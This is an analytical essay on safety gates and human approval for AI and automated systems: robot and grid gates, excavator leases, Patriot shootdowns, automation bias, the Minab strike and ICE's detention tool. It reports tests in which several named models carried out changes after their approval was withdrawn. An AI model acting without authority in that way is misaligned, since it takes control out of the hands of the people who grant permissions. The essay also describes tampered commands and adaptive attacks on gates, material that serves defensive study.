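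The harm rate fell by 24 percentage points, but interventions in 18% of episodes can account for at most 18 of those points. Something other than blocked plans, perhaps variation between runs, must account for the rest. The low intervention rate makes sense because the original tests were largely about where a robot goes, whereas household hazards often depend on an object's state, such as a stove left on beside a cloth. Performance on one set of dangers is a poor guide to performance on another, so neither set of tests is a good guide to performance on an army base, where the dangers would be different again.

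*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, in which a language model lists the hazards of a command and fixed rules then determine whether the robot may carry it out. The gate rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers to a person if a critical fact is missing or if no human-written safety template covers a hazard. It authorises all other commands.

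Deferring on an unfamiliar hazard is a sensible use of the allowlist principle, but the gate can defer only on hazards that the model has listed. If the model omits one, no rule applies and the gate authorises the command, so the omission has the same effect as a gap in a denylist.

### Predicting the state of a power grid

When a rule can be checked with equations from physics, no language model has to interpret it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for agents that help run a power grid. The agent can change a generator's output, disconnect a branch (a line or transformer), cut off some customers' supply, or do nothing. In the paper's example, a tampered work order tells the agent to disconnect a heavily loaded branch to clear a diagnostic code. The command is well formed, but it may overload other branches or cut off part of the network.

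The gate contains a *digital twin*, a mathematical model of the grid in its present state. For state *x* and command *a*, the twin predicts the next state *f̂*(*x*, *a*). The gate releases the command only if it is well formed and

*f̂*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*

where *S* is the set of states in which:

- the network is in one piece and its equations have a solution;
- no branch carries more than its rated power;
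- every generator is within its limits;
- the supply cut off is within a total limit and a stricter one for critical customers.

The prediction uses a simplified model known as DC power flow:

*p* = *A*<sup>T</sup>*BAθ*,  *f* = *BAθ*

Here *p* is the power entering or leaving at each junction, *A* records which branches join which junctions, and *B* describes how readily each branch carries power. The program solves the first equation for *θ*, the electrical angles at the junctions, then uses the second to calculate *f*, the flow on every branch. To test a disconnection, it removes the branch from the model and solves the equations again. The whole check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds on a test network of 14 junctions and 20 branches.

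If the gate rejects a command, it sends nothing, lists the limits the command would break, and passes the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

Rafy proves that no released command leads to a state outside *S*, on three assumptions. Every command must pass through the gate, the equipment must execute only released commands, and the prediction must exactly match reality for every quantity in the limits. In practice, an operator has to trust:

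- the gate's own code;
- the estimate of the grid's present state, and so the meters behind it;
- the model of the network, including the equipment ratings;
- the list of limits;
- the access controls that keep other programs away from the equipment.

In the main result, no unsafe commands were released in 500 simulated attacks, compared with 421 when nothing checked the commands. A check of each command's format let all 421 through because all were well formed. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the prompt let through 210.

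Rafy is careful not to overstate the zero result. The commands came from a random generator, designed to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time, rather than from a language model. The same equations labelled commands as unsafe and decided whether to release them, so the labels and decisions had to agree unless the code had a bug.

In the informative test, Rafy varied the true loads or ratings without updating the gate's figures, then counted how many of the truly unsafe commands the gate released.

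| Size of the error | Loads measured wrongly, in random directions | True branch ratings below the gate's figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Random errors in the loads partly cancel out, but overstated ratings don't, because every branch can carry less power than the gate's model assumes. A gate could add a safety margin, for example by treating each branch as if it could carry only 80% of its rating, but it would then refuse some harmless commands. Rafy's simulation also leaves out voltage, cascading failures and sequences of several commands, so the rate on a real grid could be higher at any size of error.

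### Approving one exact movement

An excavator's movements last many seconds, and the operator may change their mind halfway through. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated 30-tonne excavator whose language-model planner proposes actions such as "dump at site A". The operator's instructions, called a mission contract, list the permitted sites, actions and limits.

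An approval of "dump at site A" would still not specify how the machine moves to get there. Trusted software therefore first converts the action into a complete movement, with angles for the swing, boom, arm and bucket at each moment. Other code checks samples of that movement against the limits of the joints and hydraulics. The gate then issues a *lease*, an approval tied to the action, the exact movement, the machine's state and the contract.

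The gate checks again just before the movement starts. It confirms that the lease is genuine and unused, that the movement is the approved one, and that the permission still stands. It locks the records during this check so that nobody can withdraw the permission between the check and the start.

A loaded arm sags slightly while it waits, so the gate lets each joint drift by roughly 6 degrees, a tolerance calculated from how close the movement comes to the machine's limits. The joints had moved a little in all 52 delayed starts with a loaded bucket, so a gate that required an exact match would have refused every one. The tolerance applies only to the machine's position, and the movement itself must still match the approved one exactly.

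The researchers ran 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate ones on the gate's software. The full gate started no unauthorised movements and accepted all the legitimate ones. Weaker gates did much worse:

| What the gate checked | Unauthorised movements started |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 504 |
| Whether the machine could safely make the movement | 504 |
| The contract's limits, with or without the physical check | 240 |
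| Everything at approval, but only the lease's authenticity, expiry and single use at the start | 120 |
| Everything at approval and again at the start | 0 |

The physical check stopped none of the 504 because its limits covered only the machine, and a smooth, mechanically sound movement can still tip soil in the wrong place. The 120 cases in the fourth row came from changes after approval, such as a withdrawn permission or a substituted target. An automated attacker that adapted to the gate's refusals also failed to get past the full gate in 5,120 attempts.

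### Stopping a loaded machine

During the movement, software checks every 10 milliseconds whether the permission is still valid and the machine is on its path. If either check fails, the software sends a stop command, and the machine needs a new lease before it can resume.

Stopping an excavator in mid-swing is difficult because it requires further movement, and the bucket may hold more than a tonne of soil. The software calculates a trajectory that starts from the planned position, speed and acceleration at that moment and ends at rest, with the bucket curled back to hold the load. It tries durations from half a second to eight seconds and uses the first that passes its checks.

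The researchers compared this with freezing the target position immediately. They closed the dump site at ten different moments in each of four loaded runs.

| | Freeze at once | Calculated stop |
|---|---|---|
| Highest swing torque, as a share of the nominal limit | 102% | 74% |
| Furthest swing back | 24.9° | 0.05° |
| Longest time to settle | 6.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Most soil dropped on the closed site | 0.24 m³ | 0.33 m³ |

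A gate that checked only at the start let up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil fall on the closed site. With either kind of stop, no soil fell there if the site closed before dumping began. If the site closed while soil was leaving the bucket, some always landed there, including soil already in the air.

Neither stop is better in every respect. Freezing spilled less soil, but it overloaded the swing drive and let the arm swing back almost 25 degrees, so the arm could hit someone standing beside the machine. With the calculated stop, the arm could travel up to 33 degrees further before coming to rest. A rule to "fail closed" isn't enough to choose between them, because the designer also has to know what surrounds the machine.

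All of this happened in a simulation, which paused for a median of 142 milliseconds while the software worked out how to stop. A real excavator would have kept moving during that time. The search for a stop succeeded in every test, but the researchers guarantee a stop only when the search succeeds.

### Approvals that lapse before the action

The excavator's gate checks the permission again at the start because approvals go out of date. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined this problem in software agents, where the effects are file changes and messages. He collected 17 published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended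 it. In one of these, a user had approved running a script, and the product would still run it after someone rewrote its contents.

He then tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. He instructed five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through the task, he withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table counts the tasks agents completed without authority.

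| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's filters refused some requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since their tools could not show that an approval had been withdrawn. But those tools could show 14 of the other changes, and every model still completed more than half of those tasks without authority. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12.

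The three commercial models nearly always obeyed a notice, so it is worth telling the agent about a withdrawal, but this can't replace a check because the withdrawal may come after the last message the agent reads. Santos-Grueiro's remedy, *commit-time authorization*, puts the check in the same indivisible operation as the change. In his tests the protected services made no unauthorised changes, as the design requires, and refused no legitimate ones in the unchanged tasks. His software took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler authorisation check.

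The check also has to confirm that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose the duty officer on the invented base approves a release based on one image. The scene changes, and a second officer approves a release based on the new image, then withdraws that approval. A badly written gate might check separately that some approval is still live (the first) and that some approval matches the current image (the second), and allow the release even though no live approval covers the current scene.

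One action can invalidate the approval for the next. In one test, all five models sent two changes together, both approved for version 7 of a record. The first change created version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, made the second change anyway in all five runs. Two weapon releases approved from the same image would raise the same problem, because the first explosion changes the scene and people may run towards it to help.

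A single indivisible operation is harder to arrange when one computer holds the approvals and another carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro lets the approval service issue a single-use reservation with an expiry time, but he proves formally that a reservation can stay valid after the approval behind it has ended. The base's signed approvals have the same weakness. If the duty officer approves a release and changes their mind five seconds later, the drone can still accept the approval for another 55 seconds. To prevent this, the drone would have to check with the approval service immediately before release and refuse if it got no answer.

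### What carries over to weapons and doors

A *geofence*, a boundary that a vehicle may not cross, carries over directly because it needs only the vehicle's position and a map. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports test flights in which language models commanded real drones. In one unplanned incident, the geofence rejected a command mid-flight, and the model recovered in one turn.

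For a weapon, the boundary has to apply to where the payload lands. The rule on the invented base tests the point named in the call, but a payload dropped from a moving drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, it travels

*d* = *v*√(2*h*/*g*)

where *v* is the drone's speed, *h* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second and a height of 100 metres, *d* is about 68 metres. If the drone flies east and releases at 2960 east, inside the zone, the payload lands at about 3028, outside it. The drone's controller can calculate this and refuse. As with the grid, a consistent error in the data would matter most. An altimeter that reads 80 metres at a true height of 100 would place every predicted landing point about 7 metres short.

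The grid's connectivity test checks whether disconnecting a branch would cut off part of the network. Code can run a similar test before locking a door, which can cut off a corridor from every exit. It can treat rooms as junctions and doors as links, remove the link that a call would lock, and refuse the call if a staff member would be trapped. This requires data on where people are, and a system that relies on badges will miss a medic who left theirs at the desk.

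*Interlocks*, mechanisms in a device that block an action until some physical condition holds, whatever command arrives, also carry over to weapons and detention systems. A lock controller could block the bolt from moving while a sensor shows the door ajar, and a drone could block a release below a minimum height. Such checks are fast. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety research, describes geometric filters that run around 100 times a second, compared with about once a second for checks that use language models. However, the filters don't take meaning into account, and they sometimes block useful movements near a boundary.

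One common technique from robotics should not carry over. Many of the filters surveyed replace an unsafe movement with the closest safe one:

*a*<sub>safe</sub> = the permitted action *a* that minimises ‖*a* − *u*‖²

where *u* is the movement the model asked for. This is reasonable for an arm about to hit a table. For a weapon aimed outside its zone, the closest permitted point is on the zone's edge, and no officer has approved a strike there. A weapon's controller should refuse the command and leave it unchanged.

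Revocation works only until the drone releases its payload. The drone can check its permission every few milliseconds on the way to a target, but a falling payload can't be recalled, just as an excavator can't take back soil that has left the bucket. Stopping the drone can also be dangerous. In the test flights, a safety pilot could cut the motors by radio without going through the model's software, and the drone then dropped. This is an excellent last resort inside a cage, but it is more dangerous when the drone is above a crowd and carrying an explosive.

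None of these systems has a reliable computed test for "this person is a lawful target". The grid gate compares megawatts with a rating, and the excavator's gate compares angles, times and places with a contract. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked depends on who they are and what they are doing, and it can change the moment they surrender. RoboGuard comes closest to assessing such a situation, using a language model that sometimes failed to recognise a hammer as a weapon.

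A gate that required a model's verdict of "lawful" before a release would be no more reliable than the model, and the verdict would be hard to test. Rafy could label 1,000 grid commands as safe or unsafe by solving an equation, but human experts would have to label 1,000 images of people, and they would disagree about some. Until there is a better test, a person has to judge whether a release is lawful, and the gate can check who made that judgment and how long ago.

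## Patriot missiles in 2003: how much an operator's approval adds

A gate can require a person's judgment before a weapon fires, but this helps only if the person catches mistakes. The US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, are a well-documented test of this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they had trained operators and fixed software rules, with no language model involved. Within eleven days, they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

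A Patriot battery's radar tracks an object, and its software classifies the object by its flight path and other characteristics. The operator's role then depends on the mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (a human "in the loop"), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

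Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary air traffic, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence a decision.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

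The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Several safeguards that could have revealed the mistake all failed.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the descending Tornado met them |
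| Encrypted identification signal | The battery sent its query, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The operators | Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

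The board lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, but by "autonomous" it means that the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters and had to relay messages through a neighbour. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, but the engagement mode is not given.

The identification rule also had a weakness: it counted silence as evidence that an object was a missile, even though a friendly aircraft with broken equipment is silent too. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the launch. Yu and colleagues use the term "prohibition" for a rule like this, which allows an action when the relevant fact is missing. A rule that required positive proof of hostility would have blocked the launch. But enemy missiles don't answer queries either, so the proof would have had to come from another source, such as the wider air picture that this crew lacked.

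The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A reviewer might therefore have saved the aircraft by waiting a few seconds, even without noticing any error. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. US Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

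### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

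Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each site's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details.

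The accounts therefore differ on whether anyone decided to fire. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in blaming it. But he also worked on the Army's later study of human factors in the shootdowns, and his version explains how a missile aimed at no real target could have hit a jet. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

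An approval bound to one track would have made a difference only in Hawley's version. In that version, the order to bring launchers to ready acted as an approval for whatever target the software selected. If the battery had needed a bound approval, preparing and firing would have been separate steps. In Central Command's version, the centre had already chosen the track, so its approval would have been bound to the wrong one. Neither kind of approval controls what an interceptor's seeker finds after launch.

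### What the inquiries found and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war.

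When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a rare classification error can account for a large share of the alarms that reach an operator. According to the board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but those were 2 of the 11 engagements Hawley counts (18%).

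These figures count only errors that ended in a launch. An eyewitness account in the AI Incident Database describes displays that showed missiles where there was nothing or only friendly aircraft. A technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into one command post shouting "Don't shoot!" because he had information that the screens did not show.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with safe return corridors for aircraft. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning that covers all failures of the identification equipment. The US Air Force stopped allowing Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence.

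Hawley reports that the Army also added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The rules already required "positive human control", but he says nobody had clearly defined it, and he argues that in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the controls.

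### What a gate can confirm about an approval

A rule that "an operator must approve" can require that a person pressed a button, that the person had time and independent information, or that the person could realistically have refused. Code can easily verify the button press. On the invented base, a signature from the duty officer's card proves it, unless the card was lost or stolen. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have passed this test.

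Code can provide some evidence of whether an officer had enough time and information to judge a request. For example, a gate can reject an approval that arrives less than 30 seconds after the request appeared, or one from an officer who never opened the video. But it can't verify that the officer was paying attention.

Verifying that information is independent is harder still. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, a second battery seemed to confirm what the first had found. Suppose that each battery wrongly reports a missile in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.01% of cases. If the same interference or software fault causes every error, both will be wrong in 1% of cases, and the second report adds nothing. A gate that counts two matching reports treats these situations the same way, so its designers have to know where each report came from.

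Whether a person could refuse depends mostly on the organisation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but only by ignoring their training and what looked like a threat to their own lives. A gate can record how often officers refuse, but a record of 500 approvals and no refusals is ambiguous, because all 500 requests may have been sound. The base could test whether an officer would refuse a bad request by including a few with known mistakes in its exercises and counting how many the officer rejects. It would also have to make sure nobody suffered for rejecting a sound request.

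Supervisors of automatic systems have a similar problem with stopping an action, because a working stop button is little help if they don't yet understand what is happening. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair, because the evidence seemed clear only afterwards. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a more recent case. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 in December 2024, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

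### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than other available evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task. Half had only the instruments, and half also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. All participants knew that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, participants with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

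The participants were students with little at stake, so the percentages don't transfer to missile crews. But the students had accurate information, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and many still failed to use it. Adding a video feed to an approval screen therefore doesn't ensure that the feed affects the operator's decision.

Hawley's experience suggests that training can make the bias worse. The Army taught crews to trust Patriot and assessed them on routine drills. Hawley argues that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Long quiet periods make this more likely. An Army general described the operators' work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

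An approval screen could reduce the bias by showing the evidence before the agent's recommendation. It could also have the officer identify the target from the video before showing the agent's label. Both would take longer, and an officer with many requests has little time.

### How many requests one officer can review

Let *a* be the number of approval requests per hour, *n* the number of reviewers and *t* the minutes that a careful review takes. The average time available for each request is

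60*n*/*a* minutes

and careful review is possible only if *at* ≤ 60*n*.

Suppose one duty officer on the invented base does nothing but review requests. A careful review takes three minutes, long enough to watch the video, check the map and call someone who can see the area. The quickest look that could reveal a mistake takes 40 seconds.

| Requests per hour | Average time for each | What the officer can do |
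|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | Review carefully and ask questions |
| 20 | 3 minutes | Review carefully, with no slack |
| 60 | 1 minute | Look at the video and skip the other checks |
| 90 | 40 seconds | Take the quickest useful look |
| 180 | 20 seconds | Confirm a detail or two |

When requests exceed 90 an hour, the officer can no longer base most decisions on the evidence, though every approval still has a valid signature.

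The trouble starts much earlier, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each review takes exactly three minutes, the average wait before a review starts is

*W* = *ρt* / (2(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* = *at*/60

At 10 requests an hour, *W* is 1.5 minutes. At 18 an hour it is 13.5 minutes, even though the officer still has 10% of the hour free. A moving vehicle will be gone by then, so the officer will be tempted to shorten reviews well before requests exceed 20 an hour.

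A gate can limit how many requests each officer receives. If the limit is 10 an hour, the eleventh request has to wait or go to another officer. This limit is easy to enforce in code, and it gives officers time to review each request, though it can't make them use it. It also makes the staffing requirement clear, because a commander who wants 60 approvals an hour has to find six officers.

Reporters have described something close to the last row of the table. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers, speaking anonymously, said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If so,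 the review could catch cases where the target was not a man, but almost no other mistakes.

The Israeli military disputed this. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Analysts could meet that requirement with very short reviews, so the reply does not establish how long the reviews took. Logs of when each reviewer opened and closed a file could show this.

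The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, led by members of the US House of Representatives, took up the same concern at a hearing on 16 September 2026, announced in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It asked, among other things, whether military AI was eroding human control over life-and-death decisions. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, and that the person approving also needs the time and information to challenge a recommendation. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, so the hearing did not include an official answer from the armed forces.

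### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission later put the toll at more than 150.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the fullest account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express article that draws on Bloomberg's report, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The school had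 its own website, and satellite images showed separate entrances and a playground.

US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the US company Palantir, to process intelligence and prioritise targets. Military Times reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. That would be an error of omission, in which staff took the lack of a warning to mean the data was sound. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

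Maven's contribution to this particular strike is much less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. But the New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school, and the head of Central Command says that humans kept the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. His opinion is informed, but it is not evidence of who reviewed the target or for how long. Former officials had blamed people rather than AI as early as March, because people maintained the outdated data.

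If a person did approve the strike, a gate that checked only for approval would have let it through. So would a gate that checked the coordinates against a list of military sites, because the list was wrong. Checking the age of the record would have been better. Code can refuse a strike on any fixed site unless someone has compared its record with recent images in, say, the past 90 days. It can also search other databases for conflicting entries. Both checks are simple, but the search would have helped only if it covered the system that held the analyst's note.

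Speed also mattered, according to the officials. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and the military had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a fresh check takes 30 minutes per site, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours, or 63 people working one eight-hour shift. The 30 minutes is a guess, and staff would have prepared many of the targets before the war. Still, on this estimate, careful review seems to have depended mostly on staffing and priorities, at least for fixed targets such as buildings.

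### When there is no time to ask

Automation can also prevent human mistakes. At Minab, software that compared the database with recent images might have caught an error that people had left in place for years. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for such inconsistencies, according to Bloomberg's source. Such a program can check every site on a list as thoroughly at night as during the day. It works best when it can only stop or delay a strike, because staff may otherwise treat the lack of a warning as approval, as some apparently did with Maven.

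Operators cannot give useful approval for some defences. Hawley, a critic of Patriot, accepts that a large ballistic missile attack can overwhelm operators who must authorise every shot. Operators can also trust automation too little and interfere when they should not. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot certainly or probably stopped all nine missiles it engaged, and none of them caused damage or deaths.

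The Air Force's decision after the F/A-18 shootdown shows that stricter approval can be dangerous. Hawley says missile attacks often develop too quickly for a battery to get outside permission, so the new rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, which he attributes to luck. If one had come with a chemical warhead, the extra approval step might have led to far more deaths than the two shootdowns did.

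In such cases, people have to decide in advance when and where the automatic mode may run and what it may engage. A gate can enforce those limits in milliseconds. The base might permit automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, only during a declared attack and only outside the corridors for returning aircraft. The corridor limit matters because the system had reported the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the limit to ballistic missiles would not have saved it.

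This argument applies only where waiting is more dangerous than a mistaken shot. It covers an interceptor that must be launched within seconds, but not a planned strike on a building or most drone strikes on vehicles. A tool call to lock a cell door is rarely that urgent either.

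## Immigration detention software and jail doors

Before a guard or a control panel locks someone in a cell, somebody has decided to detain that person and recorded the decision. Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants, has used fixed software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help make such decisions. The software adds up points and recommends whether to detain someone, and a supervisor makes the final decision. It has no language model and sends no tool calls.

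A gate on a lock is meant to stop software from confining people without good reason. The ICE tool is also hard-coded, and a human is involved in every decision, but over the years its rules increasingly favoured detention.

### How the tool scores a person

ICE did not publish the scoring rules. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, made them public after information requests and a lawsuit that together took more than six years. An officer first enters the arrested person's identity, criminal record, immigration history and removal charges in ICE's databases. The assessment then has four parts:

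1. The officer asks about special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child.
2. The software checks whether the law makes detention mandatory.
3. The software adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from the criminal record.
4. The officer asks about family, housing and work, and the software adds up points for flight risk. Ties to the community subtract points.

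The software rates each total as low, medium or high. In the first version, a single drunk-driving charge added 7 points for danger, even without a conviction, which was enough for a medium rating. The software then used a fixed table to convert the two ratings into a recommendation.

| Flight risk | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond |
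| Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond |
| High | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond |

"With bond" means the person can leave after paying a sum of money. "Supervisor decides" means the tool makes no recommendation. The table did not apply to people whom the law required to be detained, or to those who had returned after an earlier removal. The tool recommended detention without bond for both groups.

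ICE could edit the factors, points, thresholds and table, and it made major revisions in 2014 and 2015. Of the nine combinations in the table, none led to detention without bond in the first version, two did after the first revision, and five did after the second. The number that led to detention of any kind hardly changed (five, then four, then five), so the main change was that people lost the chance to pay for their release.

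Suppose a man entered the country without authorisation in the spring of 2014. He has no criminal record, has lived at one address with his wife and child, both US citizens, for more than six months, and has a lawyer. In January 2015 his flight score would have been

−3 (lives with family) − 3 (settled address) − 3 (citizen wife or child) − 1 (lawyer) = −10

This is a low flight risk, so the tool would have recommended release. In March 2015, under the revised rules, it would have been

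14 (entered after 1 January 2014) − 1 − 1 − 1 = 11

Having a lawyer no longer affected his score, and any score of 9 or more now meant a high flight risk, so the tool would have left the decision to a supervisor. If his danger score had been medium, the tool would have gone from leaving the decision to a supervisor to recommending detention without bond.

The 14 points came from the Obama administration's policy of prioritizing recent arrivals for deportation. Evans and Koulish argue that being a priority for deportation is not evidence that someone will abscond, and they received no documents showing that ICE had tested its factors against what people did after release. Some revisions made the scores more sensible. Two traffic offences within five years had been enough for a medium danger level until ICE stopped counting most traffic offences in 2015.

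The tool also wrongly classified some people with removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law. ICE then wrongly told these people in its paperwork that they could not ask a judge to review their detention.

### What the officer and supervisor do

The officer who completes the assessment can agree or disagree with the recommendation. A supervisor then sees the two risk levels and the recommendation, and accepts or overrides it. The supervisor can open the individual factors but doesn't have to, and must give a written reason only when overriding.

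A supervisor who reads only the label "high flight risk" cannot tell that most of the score comes from a date of entry. The review can catch mistakes, but the label makes this kind hard to notice.

During the national rollout, ICE told supervisors that they could override the tool to follow local detention policy. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE later adjusted the scores and the table so that supervisors would have less reason to override. Supervisors therefore agreed with the tool partly because ICE had fitted it to what they already did.

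A detained person can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but the review isn't automatic, and many people have no lawyer to request it. Judges had refused bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001. ICE's first decision therefore often stands.

### The removal of "release"

At first, the tool could produce four recommendations. ICE removed two of them:

{release, detain with bond, supervisor decides, detain} → {release, supervisor decides, detain} → {supervisor decides, detain}

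ICE's risk assessment tool stopped recommending bond in 2015 and release in June 2017. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed the release recommendation to bring the process into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. An ICE spokesman told Vice that officers always make the final custody decision and that the tool could still recommend bond. The documents that Evans and Koulish obtained contradict his claim about bond.

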